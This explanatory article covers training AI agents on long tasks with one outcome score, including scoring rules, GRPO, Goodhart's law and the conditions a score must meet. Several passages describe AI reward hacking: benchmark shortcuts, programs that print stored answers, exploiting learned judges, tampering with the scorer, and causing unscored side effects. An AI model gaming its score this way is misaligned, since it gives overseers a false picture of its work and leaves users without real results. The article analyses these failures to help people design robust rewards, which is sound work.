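# Training AI on long tasks with a single outcome score

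## How one final score is used to train a model on a long task

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers now use it to train agents, which are language models that work in a loop, issuing a command, reading the output and choosing the next command, sometimes for hours. The simplest way to score such work is to wait until it ends and give the whole attempt one number that depends only on the result. In outcome-only training, that number is the only reward.

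Speeding up a program is a convenient example because people want programs to run faster and running time can be measured with a clock. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 32 tasks of this kind, built from scientific software and supercomputing competitions. In one, the agent must speed up SU2, a program that simulates airflow around a wing section. The agent may rewrite the solver, edit the libraries or change the compiler settings, as long as the program still completes all 250 iterations and writes five full snapshots of the flow. It has eight hours, during which it can repeatedly run a public test that rebuilds the program, tries it on a few inputs and reports whether the output is correct and how long the run took. A separate, hidden verifier then rebuilds the submitted program, runs it on private inputs and produces one number.

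That number is the share of the original running time that the agent saved. Let B be the running time of the program as supplied and T the running time of the submitted version. Let C be 1 if the program passes every correctness check and 0 if it fails any. Then

score = C × max(0, 1 − T/B)

A correct program that runs twice as fast as before scores 0.5, and one that runs ten times as fast scores 0.9. A program that leaves out a snapshot scores 0 even if it runs a hundred times as fast, and a correct program that is no faster than before also scores 0.

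An attempt (also called a trajectory, rollout or episode) is one complete run at the task, from the first command to the final submission. The horizon is the number of dependent steps in an attempt, or the working time the task needs. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of command-line tasks, applies the term "long-horizon" to work that takes hundreds of steps over tens of minutes to hours, and *T1* (2026) reports training an agent on tasks, some of which took 300 or more tool calls. In this case, the scorer is the hidden verifier, and the outcome score is the number it returns. The policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. For example, after reading a profile that shows one routine using most of the running time, the model might give a probability of 30% to rewriting that routine and 5% to changing the compiler flags.

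The reward, which is the number the training algorithm receives, need not equal the score a paper reports, so readers can't infer the reward from a reported speed-up alone. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) describes training a model to write fast code for AMD graphics chips. The model receives 0.4 if its code compiles, 1.0 more if the output is correct, and up to 1.5 more for speed. A fourfold speed-up is enough for the full 1.5. Code that compiles but computes the wrong answer therefore receives 0.4, whereas it would receive zero under Liu and colleagues' rule. Without this partial credit, a model that rarely writes correct code would almost never receive any reward.

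### From a score to a changed model

*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the training loop for agents that operate everyday applications by writing code. The current model makes a group of attempts at the same task. Hidden tests score each finished attempt, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, and the updated model makes the next batch of attempts.

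Suppose the agent makes four attempts at speeding up the program. One breaks a test, and the others make the program 1.25, 2 and 10 times as fast. Under the scoring rule above, they earn 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The average is 0.4, so the scores differ from it by −0.4, −0.2, +0.1 and +0.5. Pu and colleagues use a common algorithm, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.34. The update then makes the actions in the two above-average attempts more likely and the actions in the other two less likely. The effect is about five times as strong for the tenfold speedup as for the twofold one. (The policy-gradient formula makes this exact.) The actions in the attempt that made the program 25% faster become less likely because its score was below the group's average. If all four attempts had broken a test, every score would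 equal the average and the model would learn nothing from the task in that round.

Every action in an attempt receives the same push. If the agent lost three hours of the tenfold attempt to a dead end, the update makes the actions it took in those hours more likely too. Working out which steps caused the final score is called credit assignment, and it is hard partly because the effect of one step can depend on another. Liu and colleagues replayed the edits that agents had made to one program and found a change that made it 1.01 times as fast on its own but 6.4 times as fast once another change was in place, so neither change alone deserves the credit. Useful steps can also go unrewarded. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* points out that an agent that completes most of a task and fails at the last step can receive the same score as one that fails at once.

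The method is still workable because it is repeated over many attempts. A useless detour turns up in good and bad attempts alike, while a useful edit turns up mostly in good ones. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models, describes the effect as raising the likelihood of behaviours that correlate with correct answers. Because correlation is enough, training can also reinforce habits that accompany success without helping to produce it.

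Learning from a final result is older than language models. Games suit it well because they end in a win or a loss. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) cites the Go program AlphaGo Zero (2017) as a case where a simple, well-defined reward led to superhuman play. In 2022 and 2023, researchers experimented with training language models using correct answers as the signal. Lambert credits the first successful deployments to OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and to DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published with open weights in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a forerunner, R1-Zero, on mathematics, programming and logic problems. The reward covered the correctness of the final answer and a required layout, but did not constrain the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from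 15.6% to 77.9% during training. In those problems, the model writes one long answer and does not act on an outside environment. According to Pu and colleagues, the same kind of training has since become a core technique for agents that act over many turns.

### Comparing systems, guiding a search, updating weights

A speed-up score can be used in different ways, and Liu and colleagues use it to compare systems rather than train them. They gave the 32 tasks to 16 agents, whose average scores ranged from 25.5% to 67.4%. The score ranks agents only roughly. Scoring the same programs again changes an agent's average by about 1.5 points, and repeated runs of two agents had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points, so gaps of a few points between agents mean little. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), a similar benchmark, raises a more serious problem. Some of its largest speed-ups came from shortcuts that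 exploited the benchmark, so it calls raw speed-up "unsafe as a benchmark score" and adds hidden correctness tests and an audit of the whole attempt.

The same score can also guide a search without changing the model's weights. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) is the best-known system that does this. Language models propose programs, automatic evaluators run and score them, and a database stores the results and determines which programs go into the next prompt. The system found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication in Google's Gemini models, which made that routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that all of this happens at inference time, when the models are being run rather than trained. The model therefore starts each new problem unchanged. Search also happens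 within a single attempt. An agent in Accelerate Bench is searching when it reruns the public test after each edit and keeps the faster version. If it makes only small changes and keeps only those that help, it is hill climbing.

The model itself learns only when the score is used to change its weights, and a score that works well for comparison can fail at this. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) worked on short competition programs, which the model writes in one go without seeing any timings. They first added running time to a reward for correctness. The share of generated programs that were correct and as fast as the fastest 30% of human solutions rose by 0.6 percentage points. Unreliable timing caused much of the problem. The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, and when the researchers reran unchanged code on the busy training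 machines, its rank against human solutions moved by an average of 41.2 percentile points. They then wrote heavier tests, moved the timing to isolated machines, redesigned the reward and adapted the training algorithm. After these changes, a model with 32 billion parameters reached 30.9% on the same measure, compared with 13.7% when trained on correctness alone. These programs are far smaller than anything in Accelerate Bench, so the experiment is better evidence about noisy rewards than about eight-hour attempts.

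A finding about one of these uses may not hold for another. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried two of them on the problem of finding ideas that speed up the training of a small language model. Both methods used the same score, which rose as the small model's error fell. A search with fixed weights found a recipe that cut the training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes (the best human entry takes about 2.1). Reinforcement learning raised the average score of the ideas, but the best score in each round showed no clear upward trend. Two easy ideas made up 51 of the 128 proposals at the start and 119 of 128 by the end. The comparison is imperfect because the search used frontier models, while reinforcement learning used Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model.

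Barnes (2026), in *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, removes that confound by starting both methods from the same trained model, on the task of writing code for graphics chips. Drawing 64 programs for each of five tasks and keeping the fastest correct one beat the baseline speed on all five. After one to five weight updates on those tasks, the model produced fast and correct programs 30.6% of the time, compared with 53.3% for a single draw without the updates. This is a small preprint by one author, and five updates are very few; Barnes mentions another system that reports good results after about fifty. Both papers show that a score can be good enough to find a fast program and still, in a particular training run, fail to make the model better at finding one, but neither establishes that search beats training in general.

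### What the scorer looks at, and how it decides

People who object that one number is too little feedback for a long task may mean that the individual steps are not scored, or that a mechanical test cannot measure how good the work is. These two complaints have different remedies.

The complaint about steps concerns the choice between outcome-only training and process supervision, which gives feedback on the steps of an attempt on grounds other than the final result. In the running example, process supervision might reward the agent for profiling the program before editing it, whether or not the program ends up faster. Jia and colleagues list the usual arguments for process supervision: finer feedback, decisions that people can interpret more easily, and possibly more efficient credit assignment over long chains of reasoning. Its drawback is the human labour of marking steps. Jia and colleagues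 distinguish the two methods slightly differently, by when the feedback arrives, so they count a single overall grade for the quality of a model's reasoning as outcome supervision. That grade is not an outcome score if such a score has to be based on the result.

The complaint about mechanical tests concerns how the scorer reaches its verdict. An automatic check runs by fixed rules, as a stopwatch or a suite of tests does. The alternative is judgement, by a person or by another model. Judgement of the approach means judging how someone did or planned the work, but people and models can judge results as well: an engineer who reads only the finished program and rates how easy it will be to maintain is judging a result. In the other direction, a script can check steps without any judgement, for instance by deducting a point each time the agent edits a file outside the permitted folder. All four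 combinations are possible:

| | Looks at the result | Looks at how the work went |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Tests and a clock measure the finished program | A script deducts points for edits outside the permitted folder |
| Judgement | An engineer rates the finished program for ease of maintenance | An engineer reads the log and rates the choice of what to optimise |

The training of DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, used all four. For mathematics and code, DeepSeek-AI applied fixed rules to the result, matching final answers and running test cases. For general requests, a model trained on preferences scored helpfulness from the final summary alone, and another model scored safety from the entire response, including the reasoning. A fixed rule also measured the proportion of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language, because the model tended to mix English and Chinese.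 This last reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance.

DeepSeek-AI did not use learned judges on reasoning problems, for either results or individual steps, arguing that models learn to exploit such judges in large-scale training. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer exposure could lead the model to raise its score without giving better answers. The helpfulness judge was vulnerable to this even though it assessed only results.

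## Which long tasks one number can score

DeepSeek-AI did not need learned judges in mathematics because a fixed rule can compare a final answer with the known one. A task is outcome-gradable if someone can measure success from the result without judging the approach. Length has little to do with whether a task qualifies, since an eight-hour programming job can qualify and a one-paragraph research proposal may not. Whether a single score is enough depends on six conditions.

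### What the score has to get right

The result must come soon enough to be useful. Training runs in rounds, and each round's attempts come from a model updated on the previous round's scores, so running more attempts in parallel doesn't shorten the wait. If each result took a year, the 1,700 steps of DeepSeek-R1's final stage would take 1,700 years. Developers can avoid the wait by training on old records that already include the results, but those records cover only what people happened to try.

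The score must also track the goal for every solution the optimiser can reach, including ones no ordinary programmer would submit. Suppose a speed test always uses the same ten inputs. For edits that sincerely try to make the program faster, running time on those inputs is a good guide to running time in general. But a program that prints ten stored answers beats all of those edits on the test and is useless for anything else. Such programs are a problem even if they are rare at first. If one attempt in a thousand finds the trick, the agent's average score barely changes, but that attempt scores far above the rest of its group, so the update makes the trick more likely.

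Reward hacking means raising the score in a way that doesn't serve the goal. For the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build training tasks. The interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important quality of a task. One gave the example of a coding task in which the model can look up later versions of the code. Mistakes in a test suite do similar damage when they let incorrect programs pass.

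Scoring has to be cheap because training requires scoring many attempts. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), considers how far a system can "practice" a task. The environment has to be resettable so that a new attempt can start, efficient enough to allow many attempts, and able to reward each one. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, since a model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails. They said a task costs roughly $200 to $2,000 to build, and Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the company Mechanize of about $2,400 of computing per task. Paying a reviewer $50 to score each of 128 attempts would cost $6,400, more than building the task and the computing combined.

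The score should also change little when the same attempt is measured again. Suppose two attempts have true scores that differ by 0.1, and a single measurement has a standard deviation of 0.5. Each attempt would need about 200 measurements before the difference was twice its standard error. Training can tolerate some of this noise because lucky and unlucky measurements cancel out over many attempts, so the noise mostly wastes computing. Noise is a worse problem for a search that keeps the best-scoring candidate, because the top score tends to belong to a candidate with a lucky measurement.

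The agent must be unable to alter the scorer. Better tests don't help if the agent can write to the file that holds the result. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) mentions a human case, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who passed answers to the statewide tests to her students to improve her performance rating. The hidden verifier in Accelerate Bench guards against such tampering.

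Side effects must be either counted in the score or forbidden. An agent that speeds up a program might fill a shared disk or delete a colleague's data, and neither shows up in the running time. Counting such harms requires deciding how much each should lower the score, whereas forbidding them only requires a way to detect them. In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) had experienced engineers write rules for turning designs into web pages, phrased so that a reader of the log can see whether the agent complied. One rule requires a file of shared design settings before the agent builds any components. Such rules work only for harms and bad habits that somebody thought of beforehand, and in LH-Bench, language models still judge compliance.

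Finally, if the task has several goals, people must be able to agree on how to weigh them. A program that runs twice as fast but uses ten times the memory may or may not be an improvement. Before training starts, someone has to decide how much extra memory a given speedup is worth. That ratio has to make sense even at the extremes, because the optimiser will keep trading one for the other as long as the score rises. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out that many solutions pass the unit tests but some make better engineering trade-offs. Gupta and Chandwani give the example of a web page that compiles but ignores the company's design system.

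A score can meet all six conditions and still carry little information. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* compares outcome rewards to telling a baker "4/5" instead of explaining which parts of the cake worked. A model needs more attempts to learn from so little feedback, but the score may still rank those attempts correctly.

### Five tasks compared

| Task | A natural score | Wait for the score | Conditions that fail |
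|---|---|---|---|
| Making a program faster | Running time saved, if every test passes | Minutes | None if speed is the whole goal; otherwise the score omits some goods |
| Finding a formally checked proof | Accepted or rejected | Usually seconds or minutes | Tracking, if the formal statement differs from the intended one |
| Running a business for a year | Profit | A year | Delay, repeated measurement and tracking |
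| Choosing a clinical treatment | Survival and health | Months or years | Delay, repeated measurement and agreed weights |
| Choosing a research direction | Later use of the work | Years | Delay and tracking |

Making a program faster comes close to meeting every condition, provided that its owner wants only the same output sooner. Getting the score to track what the owner wants takes the most work, as the shortcuts in PERFOPT-Bench showed. If engineers also have to maintain the program for years, they care about readability too, which running time doesn't measure, and there is no agreed rate for trading readability against seconds.

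Tracking is much easier for proofs. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists formal checkers, unit tests and known answers as sources of verifiable reward. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of the logic. There is no equivalent of the ten stored answers, because a bizarre proof that passes a sound checker is still a proof. The weak point is the earlier step of translating the problem into formal language. If the translator forgets to exclude zero, the system may prove a trivial statement and get the full score.

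Running a business for a year is a poor fit for this kind of training because the score takes a year to arrive and nobody can rerun the same year with the same customers and a different pricing policy. A simulated company could be run quickly and repeatedly, but a strategy that works in the simulation would also have to work in the market. Developers already train agents on copies of workplace software, but one researcher told Barber and Denain that many of these copies are too buggy to be useful.

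Profit would be a poor score even for someone willing to wait for it. Holmström and Milgrom divide an enterprise's gains into net receipts and the change in the value of its assets. Receipts are fairly easy to measure, but the value of machinery or customers' goodwill is not, and most accounts apply a fixed depreciation schedule. A manager who skips $200,000 of maintenance therefore reports $200,000 more profit, and the cost of the worn-out machines appears in a later year's results. A manager who also keeps the books can manipulate the reported profit directly.

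Clinical treatment takes even longer to score. Wei (2025) observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that anyone can quickly propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years. Patients vary so much that one recovery is weak evidence that a treatment works, so a single reliable score may require a whole trial, and doctors can't assign patients to bad treatments just so a model can explore. A blood test after a month is faster and cheaper, but it is a good score only if it tracks long-term health. Patients also disagree about how much pain or fatigue an extra month of life is worth.

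The benefits of a research direction may take years to appear, and the choice of direction only partly determines the result. A good idea can fail because someone ran the experiment badly, and nobody sees what the rejected directions would have produced. Citation counts could serve as a score, but they partly measure how popular a topic is.

### When the score leaves something out

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, an employer wants an agent to do several tasks but can score only some of them, and has to decide how strongly to tie pay to the score. Paying more for one task draws the agent's attention away from the others.

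In a small example, an agent has eight hours to work on a program. It spends m hours on speed, which the scorer measures, and u hours on keeping the code readable, which it does not. Returns diminish in both, so that

value = 2√m + 2√u, with m + u = 8, and score = 2√m

| Hours on speed (m) | Hours on readability (u) | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 3 | 4.5 | 7.9 |
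| 8 | 0 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

Splitting the eight hours evenly gives the highest value, 8, and a score of 4. Maximising the score means spending all eight hours on speed, which raises the score by 41% and lowers the value by 29%. An agent that starts with two hours on speed and adds more will improve both until it reaches four, so anyone who compared the score with the value during that stretch would conclude that they rise together. The fifth hour lowers the value by less than 1%, and most of the loss comes from the last three.

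Here the neglected good only adds to the total, so neglecting it leaves much of the value intact. Holmström and Milgrom prove a harsher result for a building contractor. The client can measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure care and attention to detail. If the client pays a bonus for punctuality, the contractor puts all effort into punctuality and none into care, and a job done without care is worth nothing. The best contract then pays a fixed wage with no incentive, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

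That conclusion assumes the contractor will work a certain number of hours without a bonus and divide them as the client asks. Training has no exact equivalent of a fixed wage. The closest option is to leave the score out of training, so that the model keeps whatever balance between speed and readability it already had. That helps only if the balance was reasonable.

The model also has an exception when work on one task makes the other easier, because rewarding the measured task then supports both. This matters for programming, where readable code may be easier to speed up. An agent trained on speed alone might still learn to tidy its code, but only as far as tidying helps make it faster.

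Otherwise, the remedy is to measure the missing good, and a rough measurement can be enough. If the score in the example gave readability half its proper weight, the agent would spend 6.4 hours on speed and 1.6 on readability, for a value of about 7.6. When nobody can measure the good at all, Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. They also treat restrictions on competing activities as a substitute for incentives, useful when performance is hard to assess. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström describes moving from models focused narrowly on performance pay to a view in which firms rely heavily on such nonfinancial instruments.

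### What Goodhart's law adds

In the eight-hour example, the score measures speed accurately throughout, and the only problem is that speed isn't everything. Goodhart's law describes a different failure, in which optimising a measure breaks its connection to what it stands for. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse under pressure "for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

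Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law and occurs with any inexact measure. Selecting for a high score also selects for things other than quality that raise it, including luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one. In program search, the version with the fastest measured time will usually run somewhat slower when timed again.

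Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a score beyond the range in which it tracked the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. Similarly, a shorter running time indicates better code until the only way to shorten it further is to skip part of the calculation.

In causal Goodhart, someone changes a measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, a teacher can raise measured achievement by altering students' grades without teaching them anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a subtler case with learned scorers. Informative answers tend to be long, so a scorer may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Selecting answers by those scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

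Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began breeding them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says this effect was unlikely in its experiments because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately. It warns that its results might stop holding once models become capable enough.

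The variants require different precautions. Averaging repeated measurements reduces regressional error due to noise, but it doesn't detect a program that prints stored answers, because the program would score just as well on every repetition. To detect that, someone has to change the test inputs or inspect the program.

The harm optimisation does depends on how large the measure's errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this to errors that depend on the goal. It defines the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the error, and models optimisation as keeping only solutions with M above a rising threshold m.

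If G and ξ both follow bell curves centred on zero and are independent, the average goal among the surviving solutions is approximately

m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

If the goal has a variance of 3 and the error a variance of 1, a solution that scores m has an expected goal value of 0.75m, so a stricter threshold keeps selecting better solutions on average. The correlation between measure and goal still falls towards zero among the solutions that pass. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because the top solutions are good on average, even though the measure no longer picks out the best of them.

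In their other case, very large errors are more common than a bell curve allows, and they occur mostly where the goal is low. The average goal among solutions that pass the threshold m then shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a higher b means that extreme errors are rarer. With b = 3, doubling the threshold cuts the average goal to a quarter. Oddly, the decline is steeper when extreme errors are rarer, because in this construction an error of a given size then indicates an even worse solution. The program that prints stored answers also combines a huge error with no real value.

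These results describe selection above a threshold rather than the gradual updates of reinforcement learning. They also depend on distributions that nobody can observe in practice, as Majka and El-Mhamdi acknowledge. But they help explain why a score that agrees with expert opinion on a thousand ordinary solutions may still be unsafe to optimise, since that agreement is almost no evidence about the extremes.

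### Why easily checked tasks may be solved first

Wei argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, because reinforcement learning needs little more than a way to verify solutions. He calls this "verifier's law" and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He notes that many tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku takes much longer to fill in than to check, and a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, though any user can quickly tell whether it works.

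Wei calls a task easy to verify when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many can be checked at once, the result correlates closely with quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than only passed or failed. A model trained on such a task can make many updates, each based on a lot of information. People can make a task easier to verify by preparing for it. For example, reading code for errors is tedious, but a good set of test cases, once written, can check any number of programs. So it is often more useful to ask how much work it would take to make a task verifiable than whether it is verifiable now.

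Wei's main evidence is that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI systems have solved most of them so far. This is weaker support than it looks because, by his own account, benchmarks that lack the first four properties struggle to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. It shows that AI systems solve easily verified tasks quickly, but not how much more slowly they solve the others. "Proportional" is also a figure of speech, since nobody has quantified verifiability.

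His list is shorter than the six conditions above. It requires a close correlation between score and quality, but Goodhart effects destroy the correlation found among typical solutions. He also leaves out side effects and agents that alter the scorer. These omissions matter less for his best example, AlphaEvolve, because it searches for a single valuable answer, such as the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons, and people can examine that answer for as long as they like. A trained model, however, is later used on tasks that nobody has scored, so bad behavior it learned from a flawed score may go unnoticed.

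### Can a score teach research taste?

Research taste is the hardest test of Wei's argument. Tong and colleagues define it as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact. Sceptics argue that feedback on such ideas comes too slowly for training, because even peer reviewers often can't tell how much an idea will matter, and only years of use by other researchers settle it. On this view, model judges, human preferences and simulated research worlds are all substitutes for a result that hasn't arrived. Some conclude that AI systems will remain poor at choosing research projects long after they become good at carrying them out.

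One reply is that the results of old ideas are already known. Tong and colleagues drew 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024. The papers in each pair were matched by field and date, but one had significantly more citations. They trained a model to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts, with a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 otherwise. Training raised the accuracy of their 30-billion-parameter version from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. It scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, so it had not merely memorised old citation counts.

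They then used this judge to train another model to propose follow-up ideas. The model wrote a group of ideas for each paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's share of wins became its reward. Tong and colleagues report that the trained model's ideas have higher potential impact than the original model's. This comparison is about how promising the ideas are before anyone has tried them and other researchers have had years to respond.

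In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) object that papers in such pairs address different questions, so a judge can succeed by recognising fashionable topics or impressive phrasing. They extracted a research goal and an idea from each of about 100,000 computer science papers, left out the results, and sorted the papers into five levels by citations per year. Their judge, which is given the goal and the idea, predicted the exact level 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. Training a model on the judge's verdicts raised the share of its ideas rated impactful from 30.66% to 51.66%, while training it to imitate the ideas in past papers lowered the share to 26.61%. These ratings are also predictions, because they came from comparing each new idea with a historical one for the same goal.

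Historical records thus avoid the delay, but they make it harder to ensure that the score tracks research quality. A judge trained on published papers has seen ideas that people considered worth pursuing, and the generator can move beyond that range, where extremal Goodhart becomes a risk. The generator could also learn to name popular topics, which would raise predicted citations without improving the science. Training the forecaster can also go wrong. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that starting with reinforcement learning alone led to consistent reward hacking and incomplete reasoning, so the researchers first trained the model on examples of reasoning.

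Expert opinion is available sooner than citations. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, introduces a benchmark of 92 comparisons between AI safety research proposals, in which a model has to identify the proposal that experienced researchers prefer. The score therefore depends on expert opinion of the proposals rather than on their eventual results.

Another reply to the sceptics is that a task can look impossible to score because current attempts are bad. If every attempt is worthless, no scorer can separate better from worse. Once some are partly right, a list of specific requirements may rank them well. This argument is plausible for the parts of research that people can spell out, such as whether an experiment includes the right control. Such a list helps less with choosing between two competent proposals, because the difference may appear only in the results.

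The delay also varies between fields. Someone who proposes a faster way to train a small language model can find out within hours whether it works, so part of taste does get quick feedback. Si and colleagues trained a model on that kind of result, and it settled on two easy ideas. The feedback was quick, but the score rewarded each idea only for its own immediate gain and gave no credit for an unfamiliar idea that might have led to better ones later.

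## What theory says about learning from a final score

Even an accurate outcome score that is quick and inexpensive to obtain does not show which steps led to it, which is why *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such rewards sparse. A learner can make up for the missing information with more attempts. Theorists' estimates of how many more range from a modest multiple to a number that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about the agent's situation at each step and about how often the agent already succeeds.

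### The policy-gradient estimate

Suppose an attempt has H steps. At step t the agent is in a state s_t, which is everything relevant about its situation, and takes an action a_t with probability π(a_t | s_t). The attempt ends with a score R. Training should change the model's weights in the direction of the gradient, which is the direction that raises the average score fastest.

Nobody can find that direction by differentiating a compiler or a stopwatch, but there is a way around this. The probability of an attempt is a product of the model's action probabilities and the environment's responses, and only the action probabilities depend on the weights. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating removes the environment's terms. What remains is an estimate that needs only the score and the model's own probabilities:

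g = R × Σ ∇ log π(a_t | s_t), summed over steps t = 1 to H

Each term ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) is the change in the weights that makes the action the agent took more likely. The average of g over many attempts made by the current model is exactly the gradient of the average score. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) describes updating the weights with g as the most basic policy-gradient algorithm, usually called REINFORCE.

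R multiplies the whole sum, so irrelevant steps get the same credit as decisive ones. A task with three yes-or-no choices shows how this sorts itself out. An agent decides whether to read the manual, whether to rewrite a slow routine and whether to rename a variable. Only the rewrite matters: R is 1 if the agent does it and 0 otherwise. The model starts at 50% on each choice and has one adjustable number for each. The gradient term is then +0.5 for a yes and −0.5 for a no. Failed attempts contribute nothing because R is 0, which leaves four equally likely successful ones:

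| Attempt | Push on reading | Push on rewriting | Push on renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads, rewrites, renames | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Reads, rewrites | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Rewrites, renames | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Rewrites only | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average over all eight possible attempts | 0 | +0.25 | 0 |

In a real sample, the pushes on reading and renaming won't cancel exactly. For a single attempt, each has a standard deviation of about 0.35. Averaging 100 attempts reduces this to 0.035, a seventh of the push on rewriting.

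Longer tasks have more irrelevant choices, and each adds its own noise. If only one of H choices matters, it takes 2H − 1 attempts before the combined noise is no larger than the useful learning signal. That is 5 attempts for three choices and 399 for 200. These numbers are specific to this example, but noise grows with task length whenever the irrelevant choices vary independently. A language model also uses the same weights at every step, so noise from one step can disturb its behaviour at other steps.

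### Comparing attempts at the same task

The basic estimate is wasteful because failed attempts contribute nothing to it. Replacing the score R with R − b, where b is a constant baseline, fixes this without changing the average update. The probabilities of the possible actions always add up to one, so the gradient terms average to zero, and they still do when multiplied by a constant. With b = 0.5 in the example, every attempt, failed or not, pushes the rewrite up by 0.25. The 200-choice task then needs 199 attempts instead of 399, though the number still grows with the horizon.

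Group-relative policy optimization takes its baseline from other attempts at the same task. For a group of attempts with scores R_1 to R_G, the group-relative advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (R_i − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The algorithm multiplies every gradient term in attempt i by A_i. For the four attempts that scored 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in the earlier example, the advantages are −1.18, −0.59, +0.29 and +1.47. Comparing attempts at the same task matters because some programs are easier to speed up than others. A score of 0.5 may be excellent on a well-tuned program but poor on a carelessly written one. With one baseline for all programs, the update would make nearly everything the agent did on the carelessly written program more likely, which would add noise.

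Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight. If one attempt in a group of 64 passes a pass/fail test, its advantage is +7.9, while each failure gets −0.13. This helps the model learn from a lucky success, but it also reinforces any irrelevant actions in that attempt. A better baseline can't make up for a lack of successes. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu report that, under their assumptions, no way of estimating advantages improves on the worst-case rate of plain REINFORCE.

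### How success becomes rare

Suppose each step succeeds with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the attempt. The probability of completing H steps is then 0.95^H, which is 7.7% for 50 steps and about one in 28,500 for 200 steps. Almost every group of 64 attempts at the 200-step task would contain no successes. Small gains in per-step reliability make a large difference. At 0.99 per step, 13% of 200-step attempts succeed.

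The success rate falls so low mainly because of the assumption that errors are permanent. If the agent notices and repairs half of its errors immediately, the 200-step success rate rises to about one in 158. If it repairs nine in ten, the rate is 37%. Repairs can also come later. Suppose an agent on the right track goes wrong with probability 0.05 per step, and an agent on the wrong track recovers with probability 0.2 per step. After a few dozen steps, it is on track 80% of the time, and that share is the same at step 200 as at step 50. Length then matters mainly through errors that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file. A 0.1% chance of such an error per step would still turn 18% of successes into failures over 200 steps.

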